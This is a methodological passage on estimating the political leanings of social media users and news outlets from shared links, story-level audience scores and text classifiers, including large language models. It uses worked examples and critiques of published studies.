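Once outlets have scores, a researcher can score the Ohio user by averaging the scores of the outlets she links to. This takes two steps, and the first, scoring the outlets, requires sharers whose politics the researcher already knows. Eady and colleagues instead estimate the positions of users and outlets at the same time, using only counts of how often each user linked to each outlet.

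Manickam, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *IdeoTrace*, had already built a model that used no labels for 47,508 Twitter users in the last two months of the 2016 presidential campaign. They recorded whether a user had shared a site in each period, but not how often. They also assumed that connected users have similar views, so the model pulled those users' scores closer together. Eady and colleagues' model uses the number of links and ignores users' connections.

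The data form a table with a row for each person and a column for each site. Eady and colleagues had 699 politicians and party figures, a random sample of 10,000 American users who followed at least one politician, and 220 national news sites. Each cell holds the number of times that person i linked to site m. The model treats this number as a draw from a negative binomial distribution, a distribution for counts that allows for more variation than the simpler Poisson distribution does. The extra variation is needed because habits differ so much: one person may link to a newspaper every morning, while another with the same politics never does. The mean of the distribution is:

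expected links = exp(αᵢ + γₘ − (θᵢ − ζₘ)²)

The person's position is θᵢ and the site's is ζₘ. The activity term αᵢ is high for people who share a lot of news of any kind, and the popularity term γₘ is high for sites that people of all persuasions share. The distance is squared, as in the follow model, but it isn't multiplied by a weight, which was the role of γ in that model. A distance of one unit therefore always divides the expected number of links by about 2.7, and a distance of two units divides it by about 55.

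Here are the expected numbers of links for three invented users and three invented sites:

| Site | Popularity | Position | User at −1, activity 0 | User at −1, activity 1 | User at +1, activity 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal magazine | 1 | −1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 0.05 |
| National newspaper | 3 | −0.3 | 12.3 | 33.4 | 3.7 |
| Conservative site | 1 | +1 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 2.7 |

The more active liberal posts 2.7 times as many links to every site, so the proportions stay the same and her extra activity doesn't make her look more extreme. The conservative posts more links to the slightly liberal newspaper than to the conservative site because the newspaper is so popular. Averaging the positions of the sites they link to would score the conservative at only +0.24 and the liberals at −0.42. The model can place them correctly at +1 and −1 because the conservative's 3.7 links to the newspaper are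 few compared with the 12.3 from an equally active liberal.

Popularity also affects what a missing link means. Manickam and colleagues note that a user who never shares a site may disagree with it or may never have come across it. They therefore gave more weight to the links people had posted than to the ones they hadn't. In the count model, the absence of links to an obscure site has little effect if the expected number was already close to zero. It has more effect if the site is popular and the user posts a lot of news.

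Each site also has a dispersion term, which is higher when sharing the site is less closely tied to a person's ideology. Eady and colleagues found high values for large news organisations such as the *New York Times* and Fox News, which people across the political spectrum share, and lower values for small, specialised sites.

This method does not require knowing anyone's party. If the people who link to *The Nation* also tend to link to the Huffington Post and rarely to Breitbart, the positions that best explain the counts will put the two liberal sites near each other and Breitbart far away. To fix the scale, the researchers centre the sites' positions on zero, so zero is roughly the average news site on the list, which differs from the zeros of the audience scores. The liberal sites can come out at either end of the scale, so the researchers flip the result if they end up on the right.

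### Party priors and quoted links

The main version of the model uses politicians' party affiliations. It assumes that the positions of Democratic politicians, Republican politicians and ordinary users follow three separate bell curves, and it estimates the centre and width of each from the data. This assumption, called a prior, matters most for people who share little.

Suppose Democratic politicians average −0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. One of them has posted only a few links, which on their own suggest a position of +0.1 with a standard error of 0.5. Weighting each figure by its precision (one over the squared standard deviation or standard error) gives the party average a weight of 16 and the links a weight of 4, so the combined estimate is −0.38. If the politician had posted enough links to bring the standard error down to 0.05, the combined estimate would be +0.08, and the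 party average would hardly affect it.

With these priors, the scores separated the parties in Congress perfectly, but the model had information about each member's party. Eady and colleagues therefore ran it again with one common prior, and the two parties' distributions overlapped by only about 3%. Their *Online Appendix for "News Sharing on Social Media"* reports that the scores with and without party priors correlate at 0.99 within each party. So the separation comes almost entirely from the links, and the priors mainly affect members who tweet very little.

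The researchers also dropped every link that appeared in the quoted part of a quote tweet, which removed 18% of politicians' links and 26% of ordinary users'. That is a considerable loss, but reasonable given how many quotes of opponents Wojcieszak and colleagues found to be negative. The exclusion doesn't remove links that people paste into a new tweet in order to ridicule them. Manickam and colleagues saw such posts in their data and judged them less common than sincere ones, but gave no figure.

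### How well the scores matched votes and surveys

The sites' positions look plausible. In scores based on what members of Congress shared, the *Wall Street Journal* is right of centre, Fox News is further right and Breitbart further still. The *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and CNN are left of centre, and the Huffington Post and *The Nation* are further left. The news agencies Reuters and the Associated Press fall between the two groups.

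For members of Congress, the within-party correlation with roll-call scores was 0.76 for Democratic senators, 0.61 for Republican senators, 0.58 for House Republicans and 0.51 for House Democrats. Eady and colleagues also estimated the scores separately for each year from 2017 to 2020, which cut the median number of news links per politician from 258 to 57. The average within-party correlation fell from 0.62 to 0.47, with individual figures ranging from 0.26 to 0.63. The overall correlation stayed at 0.96, even though having less data had clearly made the scores worse.

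Even so, 57 links are far more than most ordinary users post. Members of Congress link to national news in about one tweet in 12, compared with one in 42 for the politically interested users in the sample.

The researchers tested the scores of ordinary users against a YouGov survey whose respondents had agreed to share their Twitter names. The correlation with the survey measures averaged 0.73. It was highest, at 0.78, for a scale built from eight questions on policies such as the border wall, trade and health insurance, compared with 0.71 for self-placement between left and right and 0.69 for strength of party attachment. The stronger correlation with policy views is encouraging, because a score that reflected only party loyalty should have matched party attachment best.

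These figures cover only the 481 respondents with at least five news links, and they combine liberals and conservatives. According to Eady and colleagues, users who share that much news are more polarized than other users when scored by whom they follow. With fewer people in the middle, a high correlation is easier to reach. If politicians with 57 links are hard to order within their parties, respondents with five or ten must be even harder to order among people on the same side. The researchers don't report the correlation within each side. If the Ohio user had posted five news links, her score would probably show which side she is on, but it might not show how far to that side she is.

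### The Squad: votes against links

Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Ilhan Omar, Ayanna Pressley and Rashida Tlaib were the four members of the Squad in the 2019–20 Congress. Scores based on the links they shared place all four on the far left, but scores based on their votes place them near the centre of their party.

The vote-based result depends on few votes. Lewis's post *Why are Ocasio-Cortez, Omar, Pressley, and Tlaib estimated to be moderates*, first written in 2019 for the website that publishes the roll-call scores, lists 13 roll calls on which all four voted nay although the model's average predicted probability of their doing so was below 40%. The most important was on emergency funding for the border crisis, which all but three Republicans and only these four Democrats voted against. Before the votes on border funding, the model ranked Omar, Pressley and Tlaib among the most liberal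 newcomers. By the end of the Congress, Pressley ranked 17th among 58 first-term Democrats, Ocasio-Cortez 29th, Omar 33rd and Tlaib 34th.

Thirteen votes can outweigh hundreds. Suppose a member votes with the left 500 times and against it 13 times. If the model places her at the far left, each of the 500 votes has a probability of 0.995 and each of the 13 has a probability of 0.01. Nearer the centre, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.25. Moving her there makes the 500 votes together about 12 times less likely, but the 13 votes together more than a billion billion times more likely. The more central position therefore fits much better, even though it is based on a misreading of why she voted nay.

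Lewis expected the four to drift back to the left as they cast more votes. That had not happened by the next Congress, when the Squad's members scored on the far left only after Fowler and Lewis corrected for protest votes. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2020) had already placed the Squad as by far the most liberal members, using a model in which a member can vote nay either because a bill is too far to the left or because it isn't far enough to the left. CNN (2019) noted that the four also stood apart from other Democrats on DW-NOMINATE's second dimension, which in recent years has separated party insiders from outsiders.

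The links that members post and their corrected votes place the Squad in similar positions. Since posting and voting are different kinds of behavior, this is good evidence that the standard roll-call scores misplace the Squad.

The standard scores may still suit some purposes. *Semantic Scaling* (2024), which uses language models to estimate ideal points, treats the case as a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a scale measures the intended concept. When its method included every available item, it placed the House factions roughly where DW-NOMINATE does, and the paper recommends choosing items that fit the concept. Omar's record of breaking ranks is useful for predicting whether she will vote with her party on the next spending bill, but misleading as a guide to what policies she would like.

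Shared links have a different bias, because they measure how politicians present themselves. Eady and colleagues found that members from safer seats shared more ideologically extreme news, even after accounting for their voting records. Members in competitive districts may avoid such links for fear of putting off moderate voters. The Squad's members all represented heavily Democratic districts, which may explain part of the distance between them and other Democrats.

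Devin Nunes, a Republican from a fairly evenly split California district, is a harder case. Eady and colleagues note that he had the most moderate voting record in the Freedom Caucus, a group of the most conservative House Republicans, and that he voted to the left of the median Republican in Congress. The news he shared put him much further right, which fits his reputation as one of Trump's most vocal supporters. But politicians build such reputations partly through what they post, so this match proves little. Unlike the Squad, Nunes has no corrected voting score that matches the links he shared. Both scores may be right, since he may have been more moderate in his votes than in his public messages.

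Errors in roll-call scores also carry over to any outlet scores based on them. The four Squad members' roll-call scores average −0.32, so Messing and colleagues' method would give the same score to a socialist magazine that only these four shared. That is barely to the left of the −0.28 that the *New York Times* received in the earlier Congresses. The joint model avoids this problem because it doesn't take positions from roll calls.

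### The same users scored by links and by follows

Eady and colleagues also scored the same ordinary users with Barberá's follow-based method and 2018 data, and compared both sets of scores with those of members of Congress.

| | Ordinary users on the left | Ordinary users on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Scored by links | Many are further left than every member of Congress | A few are further right than every member of Congress |
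| Scored by follows | The typical user is less extreme than many Democratic members | The typical user is less extreme than many Republican members |

A researcher who asked whether politicians are more extreme than the politically interested public would therefore get opposite answers about the left from the two methods, even when studying the same people. Eady and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method measures. The follow method scores users by whom they choose to follow, but it scores politicians by who follows them, which seems to reflect how those followers perceive them. Both groups share links, so the link-based model can compare them directly.

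Some of the difference may also come from how the follow method calculates scores. In the earlier correspondence analysis example, the activist scored −1.73, while Ada, the activist's only follower, scored −1.22 because she also followed more moderate accounts. A user's score is close to an average of the scores of the accounts she follows, so it tends to be less extreme than the most extreme of them. That would make many politicians score as more extreme than the typical user even if the two groups had the same opinions.

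The link-based comparison also reflects more than opinions. A Democratic senator and a private citizen with identical views may share different news because the senator has to win an election. Their scores would then correctly show that the citizen posts more partisan news, but the senator would seem more moderate when he or she is only more cautious.

The comparison covers only people who followed at least three political accounts and shared at least five news stories. It also compares the distributions of the two scores without matching the scores user by user. The two methods could therefore rank users similarly from left to right but place Congress differently relative to them.

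## Why an outlet's average score can misdescribe its stories

Audience scores and the joint model of users and outlets both give every story on a site the same position. The Ohio user's link to the *Wall Street Journal* counts the same whether it leads to a report on Donald Trump's business dealings or an editorial defending him. This does little harm if all of an outlet's stories attract a similar mix of sharers, but they may not.

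Suppose a platform has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and two outlets each publish ten stories. Exactly 100 people share each story.

| Outlet | Stories | Democrats who share each one | Republicans who share each one | Story score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News agency | All ten | 50 | 50 | 0.00 |
| Opinion site | Five | 90 | 10 | −0.80 |
| Opinion site | The other five | 10 | 90 | +0.80 |

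A news agency and an opinion site can both have an average score of zero, even though different people share their stories. Left-leaning and right-leaning users might both share all of the agency's stories, while each group mostly shares a different half of the opinion site's.

The scores of an outlet's stories can vary less when their average is extreme. On a scale from −1 to 1, if equally popular stories average m, the standard deviation of their scores can't exceed √(1 − m²). That limit is 1 for an outlet at zero, but only 0.44 for an outlet at −0.9.

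In *Curation Bubbles*, Green, McCabe and colleagues (2025) measured how often real outlets resemble the opinion site. They expected this to be common on social media, where people see single stories chosen by other users instead of buying a whole newspaper. Partisans choose stories that help their side, whichever outlet published them, and tend to have followers who agree with them. A curation bubble is a set of users who share and see stories with the same appeal from many outlets. The bubble need not be political. For example, Taylor Swift's fans will share a story about her from the sports channel ESPN. In politics, a story may be especially useful when it comes from an outlet that people associate with the other side, because that makes it more credible.

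### Scoring single stories

Green and colleagues searched 290 million Twitter profiles for names and locations that matched a single voter in a city, or in a state if the profile gave no city. This produced a panel of 1.6 million accounts. A commercial company had estimated each voter's probability of identifying as a Democrat, from 0 to 100. The researchers subtracted this number from 50 and divided the result by 50, so a voter with a probability of 90 gets −0.8 and one with 20 gets +0.6. A story's score is the average score of everyone who shared it, and an outlet's score is the average over all shares of its stories.

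They used these estimates because many states don't record party registration. When they recalculated the scores from registered Democrats and Republicans alone, the two versions correlated at 0.95 for stories and 0.88 for outlets, so using the estimates made little difference to how stories and outlets ranked.

The Twitter analysis covers 369,675 political stories from 718 sites, each shared at least ten times in 2017 and 2018. It excludes links in quote tweets, where most hostile sharing occurs.

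The Facebook data cover January 2017 to February 2021. They show how many people in each of five groups, from very liberal to very conservative, saw, clicked on, reacted to or shared a link, but contain no data on individual users. Facebook assigned people to these groups by the political pages they followed, and added random noise to every count to protect users' privacy. The noise is equally large for popular and obscure links, so it distorts small counts most. Green and colleagues therefore kept only links with at least 1,000 shares, 10,000 views, 5,000 clicks and 5,000 reactions, which left 214,995 political stories from 780 sites.

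Noise can even make a count negative. Suppose 1,000 very liberal people and nobody else share a story, but noise changes the two conservative counts from zero to −50 and −100. The story's score would then be −1.32, although its true score is −1, the lowest on the scale. To correct for this, the researchers add the size of the most negative count, here 100, to all five counts, which changes the score to −0.83. This correction makes very partisan stories look less partisan, so it can't be the reason that Green and colleagues found so many of them.

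### The *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*

Some differences between stories' scores are due to chance, because a story with few sharers can easily attract an unusual group. To allow for this, Green and colleagues asked what scores would be likely if each story's sharers were drawn at random from everyone who shared the outlet's stories.

On Twitter, the *New York Times* has a mean of −0.59, and individual shares have a standard deviation of 0.59. A *Times* editorial condemning the shooting of Steve Scalise, a Republican congressman, had 175 shares in the panel. For a story with that many shares, 99% of random draws would fall within:

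−0.59 ± 2.57 × 0.59/√175

This is an interval from about −0.70 to −0.47. The editorial scored +0.25, far outside it. Another editorial, criticising a court decision on voter registration, scored −0.72 with 75 shares. That is to the left of the average, but within the wider interval of −0.76 to −0.41 that applies to a story with so few shares.

With enough shares, even a trivial difference falls outside the interval. The researchers therefore widened it by 0.1 in each direction, about the distance between Breitbart and the *National Review*, a more traditional conservative magazine. They counted a story as atypical only if it fell outside the wider interval.

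The Scalise editorial wrongly linked a map from Sarah Palin's political action committee to an earlier shooting, and the newspaper had to correct it. Some conservatives may have shared the editorial in anger, so it isn't an ideal example of a story that conservatives shared because they liked it.

Green and colleagues report these percentages of atypical stories:

| Outlet | Twitter | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
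| Fox News | 3% | 15% |
| *New York Times* | 5% | 21% |
| RT | 14% | 77% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 21% | 91% |
| Mediaite | 39% | 95% |

Mediaite, which mainly posts clips of politicians and pundits from both sides, has an audience score near zero and the highest percentage of atypical stories on both Twitter and Facebook. Across all sites, after adjusting for the numbers of stories and shares, an outlet whose audience score is 0.1 closer to zero has a percentage of atypical stories that is about 4 points higher on Twitter and 10 points higher on Facebook. This is partly because scores near the ends of the scale have less room to vary.

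The Facebook percentages are higher largely because stories there have many more shares, which narrows the intervals. With only ten shares, a *Times* story on Twitter would have to score above roughly zero to count as atypical, and it could never count as atypically liberal, because the lower limit would be below −1. The 5% therefore includes only *Times* stories with clear evidence of an unusual audience, and the true proportion is probably higher.

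The *Wall Street Journal* scored −0.34 on Twitter. That looks mildly liberal, but the average share of a political story in the panel scored −0.39, so the newspaper's sharers were close to the average for the platform. Its individual stories were often far from that average. These are some of the most one-sided among those with at least 250 shares:

| Headline | Kind of article | Score |
|---|---|---|
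| Trump Organization Tied to Deal to Keep Stormy Daniels Quiet | News | −0.69 |
| How the House GOP Health Plan Compares to the ACA | News | −0.68 |
| Mueller's Fruit of the Poisonous Tree | Opinion | +0.46 |
| U.S. Consumer Confidence Hits 14-Year High | News | +0.50 |
| The FBI's Trump 'Insurance' | Opinion | +0.51 |

All ten of the most Democratic stories were news reports, mostly bad news for Republicans, while most of the ten most Republican stories were conservative opinion pieces. The newspaper's well-known divide between its newsroom and its opinion pages explains much of this difference, but not all of it. Republicans shared the report on consumer confidence, which was good news for a Republican president, about as disproportionately as they shared the editorials.

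In Facebook's data, story scores were more extreme than outlet scores for views and clicks as well as for shares and reactions. Shares and reactions, which other people can see, were more one-sided than clicks, and views were the least one-sided.

### Checking the story scores by hand

A story's score could still be unusual for reasons unrelated to its content, such as one popular account happening to post it. Green and colleagues therefore had nine graduate students and postdoctoral researchers read headlines and short summaries and judge whether each story would appeal more to Democrats, more to Republicans or equally to both. Each person judged 500 of the 1,000 stories in the sample. Green and colleagues dropped one person whose answers differed from everyone else's, and the other eight agreed moderately well (0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

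The judgements correlated at 0.75 with the story scores and at 0.55 with the outlet scores. The story scores alone accounted for 55% of the variation in the judgements, and adding the outlet scores raised this to only 57%. If conservatives had mostly shared stories to attack them, the stories with conservative audiences would not have looked appealing to Republicans. Hostile sharing may therefore explain individual cases like the Scalise editorial, but it can't explain the overall pattern.

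The sample favoured stories whose scores were far from their outlet's, so it is a good test of which score to believe when the two disagree. But it exaggerates how much accuracy a researcher loses by using outlet scores for ordinary stories. For most *Times* stories on Twitter, the two scores may be so close that the choice hardly matters.

Green and colleagues ask researchers to choose between outlet scores and story scores case by case. They accept that theory or practical limits sometimes justify outlet scores, and think the two may give similar results outside social media, because other users don't select the stories there.

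Their own results suggest that outlet scores are fairly safe to use for strongly partisan sites. They may also be the only option for stories that few people share. If individual shares vary as much as they do for the *Times*, the score of a story with ten shares has a standard error of 0.19, and a score based on two or three shares is barely usable.

### Conservatives who look more liberal than they are

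Errors in outlet scores carry over to users. Imagine a conservative who posts two *Wall Street Journal* opinion pieces, the Scalise editorial and one story from a conservative site:

| Link | Outlet score | Story score |
|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece | −0.34 | +0.50 |
| *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece | −0.34 | +0.50 |
| *New York Times* editorial | −0.59 | +0.25 |
| Story on a conservative site | +0.60 | +0.60 |
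| Average | −0.17 | +0.46 |

This user looks slightly liberal by the outlet scores but clearly conservative by the story scores. Eady and colleagues' model doesn't fully avoid the problem, because it can't distinguish someone who posts only the *Journal*'s editorials from someone who posts only its news reports.

Green and colleagues compared averages based on outlet scores with averages based on story scores for panel members who had shared at least five political stories. Among those with less than a 35% chance of being Democrats, 28% were to the right of zero by outlet scores and 39.1% by story scores. The share to the right of +0.5 was 1.5% by outlet scores and 7.3% by story scores.

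Some of this improvement may be circular, because a user's own share counts towards the story's score. If a story has ten shares, each sharer contributes a tenth of the score and pulls it towards their politics. Leaving out the user's own share would remove this effect.

Even with story scores, about 60% of these unlikely Democrats scored at or to the left of zero. That doesn't mean they shared liberal news, because the average share on Twitter was well to the left of zero.

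### Shared outlets and political sides in Argentina

Two studies of Argentina's 2019 presidential election tested directly whether the outlets people share reveal their politics. The main contenders were a centre-left coalition led by Alberto Fernández and Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, and President Mauricio Macri's centre-right coalition. Earlier researchers had trained a program on political hashtags to identify which coalition Twitter users supported. The program used the text of users' tweets and ignored which outlets they linked to, so its labels provide a fairly independent check.

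del Pozo, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Relationship Between News Source Sharing and Political Beliefs*, applied correspondence analysis to a table of how often 120,626 users had linked to each of 12 outlets. The users formed two clusters. The larger one shared *Clarín*, *La Nación* and similar outlets, and the smaller one shared *El Destape* and *Página 12*. Since *Clarín* and *La Nación* lean to the centre-right and *Página 12* to the left, the axis looked like a measure of ideology.

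But when the researchers compared the two clusters with the labels, only centre-right users were concentrated where expected, in the cluster around *Clarín*. Centre-left users were spread over both. The researchers suggest this is because *Clarín*, *La Nación* and the news site Infobae dominate the Argentine market, with about 20 million readers each in 2020.

A link to a left-wing outlet is much stronger evidence of a user's ideology than a link to a right-wing one. Suppose centre-left users post 60% of their links to left-wing outlets and 40% to right-wing ones, while centre-right users post 5% and 95%. A left-wing link is then 12 times as likely to come from a centre-left user as from a centre-right one, while a right-wing link is only 2.4 times as likely to come from a centre-right user as from a centre-left one.

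Retweets separated the two sides better. After removing all retweets with news links, del Pozo and colleagues found two large communities of nearly equal size, one clearly centre-left and the other clearly centre-right. However, the comparison may favour retweets. If the program that labelled users also read the messages they retweeted, people who retweeted the same accounts would tend to get the same label.

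In a second study, *Analyzing User Ideologies and Shared News During the 2019 Argentinian Elections*, del Pozo, Pinto and colleagues (2024) looked at the articles themselves. They used a program to classify each mention of the candidates as positive, negative or neutral, and calculated:

bias = [(positive − negative for Macri's side) − (positive − negative for Fernández's side)] / all mentions

An article with one negative mention of Macri and five mentions of Fernández, two positive and three neutral, scores (−1 − 2)/6, or −0.5.

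Centre-left and centre-right users both shared articles from *Clarín*, *La Nación* and Infobae, but they chose different ones. Centre-left users shared *La Nación* articles with an average bias close to zero, while centre-right users shared articles from the paper that were more favourable to Macri. Centre-right users' posts from both *Clarín* and *La Nación* were mostly stories about the justice system, whereas centre-left users were more inclined to post the papers' stories about wages and inflation.

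These results resemble Green and colleagues' findings, though they come from a different country and a measure based on content instead of audience. But the differences are modest. Across all outlets, the average bias was about −0.10 for articles shared by centre-left users and +0.03 for those shared by centre-right users, on a scale from −1 to +1. Because the gap between the group averages is so small and the program often scores individual articles wrongly, the bias of the articles a user shares wouldn't reliably show that user's politics.

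del Pozo and colleagues conclude that users' preference for news that suits their side appears only in the articles' content, but their own figures show it in the choice of outlets as well. Centre-right users largely ignored *El Destape* and *Página 12*. So the outlet does contain information about a user's politics, especially when it is one that the other side avoids.

### Accurate stories that support misleading claims

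Misinformation researchers have a similar problem when they label whole sites as reliable or unreliable. In *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news* (2025), Goel, Green and colleagues examined accurate articles that people can use to support false claims. One example is a 2022 *Washington Post* headline, "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths". It was true, but it didn't mean the vaccines had failed. If 90% of people are vaccinated and the vaccine cuts the risk of death by 80%, vaccinated people will still account for 64% of deaths because there are so many of them. The newspaper later changed the headline.

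To find such articles, Goel and colleagues used tweets from the same voter panel, from May 2018 to November 2021. They identified fake news sites from the ratings of NewsGuard, a company that assesses news outlets, and looked for mainstream articles shared by users who had also shared content from those sites. A popular article will have some sharers in common with almost anything, so they adjusted for popularity. They then compared the 1% of mainstream articles with the strongest ties to fake news with articles from the same outlets that had much weaker ties.

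A program reduced the sentences in each article to short statements of who does what to whom, such as "vaccine cause shingles". The researchers checked these against more than 27,000 statements from claims that fact-checkers had judged false or that recurred on fake news sites. The articles linked to fake news averaged 0.94 matching statements, compared with 0.58 for the others.

Part of this difference reflects ideology, because articles with right-leaning audiences contained more of the statements. After the researchers accounted for audience partisanship, an article linked to fake news had about 1.24 times the odds of containing at least one. If half of the other articles contained one, about 55% of the linked articles would.

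An article can match without supporting a falsehood. One of the most frequent matches was "russian hack dnc", and Robert Mueller's investigation concluded that Russians had hacked the Democratic National Committee. Goel told UMIACS, the University of Maryland's institute for advanced computer studies, that users who promote misleading narratives borrow the credibility of mainstream sources. The matches alone can't establish that motive, since people may share both kinds of article because the subject interests them.

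The tweets that share an article are better evidence of why users share it. In one case study, Goel and colleagues looked at how people shared an article in *The Hill*, a political newspaper, headlined "Top health expert says vaccinated people are spreading delta variant". The article reported that health experts were encouraging more vaccinations, but users posted it with comments attacking the vaccines. Neither the outlet's reputation nor the article's content would have revealed that purpose.

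## Inferring a user's politics from what they write

A user's own words can explain a shared link. They can also help in inferring the politics of people who leave few other traces, such as the Ohio user, who writes mostly about her garden and high-school football, and occasionally about a school tax.

Most methods label a user by scoring each of their posts, for instance as Democratic or Republican, and then combining the scores. Combining them can correct for many misclassified posts. If a program is right about 62% of posts and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 23 posts by one person will be right almost 90% of the time. In practice the gain is smaller because the errors aren't independent. Someone who sounds like the other side in one post will often sound that way in the next.

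### Hashtags, word counts and trained classifiers

Early methods looked for partisan hashtags such as #MAGA or #Resist. These methods can't label people who don't use such hashtags, and they mislabel people who post under the other side's, as many right-leaning users did in Conover and colleagues' study.

Word counts use more of the text. Suppose conservatives write "border" three times as often as liberals, and liberals write "climate" twice as often as conservatives. A post that contains each word once is then 1.5 times as likely to come from a conservative as from a liberal. A classifier learns weights like these from texts by people whose side the researcher already knows.

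Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023), in *Party Prediction for Twitter*, surveyed methods of both kinds and network-based methods, and found reported accuracies from 66% to 97%. Much of that range came from testing on different users. One method, based on a list of politically loaded words, scored between 62.5% and 97.2% depending on the users, and did best on people who followed politicians.

They therefore ran many methods on the same 655 Twitter users from around the 2020 election:

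| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| List of politically loaded words | 92.4% |
| Labels spread through shared hashtags | 92.6% |
| Barberá's follow-based score | 96.4% |
| Labels spread through retweets | 97.2% |
| Language model trained on users' tweets | 97.6% |

RoBERTa, the language model in the last row, was trained to predict the author's party from a single tweet. Each user's label was then decided by a majority vote over their tweets. This method did as well as the best network methods. In a larger test, it could label every user, while the follow-based score covered 93%.

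But these users were easy to classify, because everyone in the sample had a word like "conservative" or "Biden" in their profile, and everyone in the smaller test also followed at least one political account. About three quarters of the posts in the data were retweets, so a program that reads all of a user's posts is partly reading other people's words.

Retweet-BERT combines text with retweets on purpose. Jiang, Ren and Ferrara (2022), in *Retweet-BERT*, ignored tweets altogether and used the short description in each user's profile, on the grounds that people use it to say who they are. A language model turns each description into a list of numbers, which works like a position on a map. Training then moves the positions so that users who retweet each other end up close together. For users i and j with a retweet between them, and a user k with no such tie to i, it reduces the penalty

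max(d(i, j) − d(i, k) + 1, 0)

where d is the distance between two users. If j is 2 units from i and k is 2.5 units away, the penalty is 0.5. It falls to zero once k is at least one unit further away than j. Finally, the model learns where left and right lie on this map from users whom the researchers labelled by the hashtags in their profiles or by the outlets they shared.

Jiang and colleagues report F1 scores for Retweet-BERT of 96% on tweets about COVID-19 and 97% on tweets about the 2020 election. The first score is flattering because it seems to be the F1 for the larger political group alone, though they describe it as an average over both groups. By the same measure, a program that puts everybody in the larger group scores 83%, when a true average would be 41%. Retweet-BERT's accuracy on the COVID-19 data is still good, at 93.5% compared with 71% for that program.

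Some of the labels also came from profile hashtags that the model could read. For a fairer test, the researchers tried to classify 100 random users without such labels by hand, but couldn't place 15 of them. On the other 85, Retweet-BERT had an F1 of 0.93, compared with 0.91 for the best method that used only profiles and 0.92 for the best that used only retweets. With so few people, those gaps amount to one or two users.

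### Asking a language model

All of these methods need examples of people whose politics the researcher already knows. A large language model, trained on general text, can follow a written instruction instead. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, gave people's writing to OpenAI's GPT-4o and to Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta. They had each model classify the writer as closer to the Republican or the Democratic Party and rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

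Some of the writing came from Debate.org, a site where pairs of users argued for and against a motion. Lee and colleagues used 22,265 arguments by 3,511 people who had stated a party, almost equally divided between Democrats and Republicans. Reddit users don't state a party, so Lee and colleagues took 1,000 people whose comments were well received in the forum r/Conservative and 1,000 from r/democrats, and used the forum as each person's label. They discarded everything these people had written in those two forums. Because most Reddit comments are a few words long, they combined each person's comments in the same forum into one text, which gave about 23 texts per person.

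GPT-4o's F1 on single texts was 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, where 0.5 is chance. Llama's was 0.619 and 0.534. So one text told the models something about its author, but not much. The scores rose considerably when Lee and colleagues used only the answers in which GPT-4o was most confident for each user:

| GPT-4o's F1 | Single texts | Users, from the most confident answers |
|---|---|---|
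| Debate.org, non-political | 0.619 | 0.685 |
| Debate.org, political | 0.711 | 0.750 |
| Reddit, non-political | 0.606 | 0.799 |
| Reddit, political | 0.776 | 0.829 |

They compared three ways of combining the texts. A majority vote counts every text equally. The confidence-weighted average gives each text a value of 0 for Democratic or 1 for Republican, weights it by the model's confidence, and rounds the result. The maximum-confidence method takes a majority vote among only those texts to which the model gave its highest rating for that user. Here are two invented users with five texts each, where R3 means "Republican, confidence 3":

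| Texts | Majority vote | Confidence-weighted | Maximum-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, R1, R2, D3, D4 | Republican (3 of 5) | 4/11 = 0.36, Democratic | Democratic (D4 only) |
| R3, R3, R3, D4, D1 | Republican (3 of 5) | 9/14 = 0.64, Republican | Democratic (D4 only) |

The maximum-confidence method did best in 10 of 12 comparisons, although ignoring most of what somebody wrote seems wasteful and, for the user in the second row, looks rash. It probably did well because GPT-4o's least confident answers were no better than coin-flips, while its most confident ones had an F1 above 0.8. When pieces of evidence are independent, the ideal weight for each is the log-odds that it is right, which is zero for a coin-flip and about 1.4 for an answer that is right 80% of the time. The weighted average gives coin-flips a weight of 1, so twenty comments about football can outweigh one about health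 insurance.

This would also explain why Reddit users gained more. They had about 21 non-political texts each, compared with five on Debate.org, so at least one was more likely to reveal their politics. On average, the method used only 2.4 of the 21.

Lee and colleagues also trained conventional classifiers on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest, then gave GPT-4o the same test texts. With all topics together and a majority vote for each user, the F1 scores were:

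| | Debate.org, texts | Debate.org, users | Reddit, texts | Reddit, users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained classifier | 0.615 | 0.574 | 0.585 | 0.631 |
| GPT-4o | 0.647 | 0.674 | 0.624 | 0.676 |

GPT-4o scored highest without any training examples, but the headline figures overstate its lead. Using its confidence raised its user scores to about 0.69 and 0.73. Lee and colleagues didn't do the same for the classifiers because, they say, the classifiers give no confidence scores, but most classifiers of this kind can produce probabilities that could be used instead. Llama, with a majority vote, scored only 0.548 for Reddit users, well below the best trained classifier.

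Oddly, the classifiers did worse on Debate.org users than on single texts. This may be due to a few very active debaters, because a classifier can score well on their many texts by learning their habits. When the researchers allowed each person at most ten texts, the best classifier's text score fell to 0.572 and the difference disappeared.

Human readers took a different test from GPT-4o, so their seemingly better results are not directly comparable. Five of the study's authors read 50 comments from r/Conservative and r/democrats, along with the thread titles, and guessed which side each writer was on. They were right 85% of the time individually and 92% by majority vote. This checked whether the forum a person posted in was a reliable label for their politics. The models were given no comments from those forums, and the readers were not tested on posts about nonpolitical topics such as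 cars.

Developers have released much stronger models since GPT-4o came out in 2024, and researchers already use newer ones for this task. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026), for example, used gpt-5.4-mini and the small open model Qwen3.5-4B to label each Reddit post's writer as liberal, centrist or conservative, and kept only the posts for which both models gave the same label.

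Keeping only the posts on which two models agree can make the labels more accurate, but the rate of agreement doesn't measure accuracy. If two models each choose the right party 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 58% of posts and are right about 84% of those. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every post but are still right only 70% of the time. Models trained on much the same web pages probably fall between these two cases. Even a perfect model couldn't infer a user's politics from a post that contains no sign of them.

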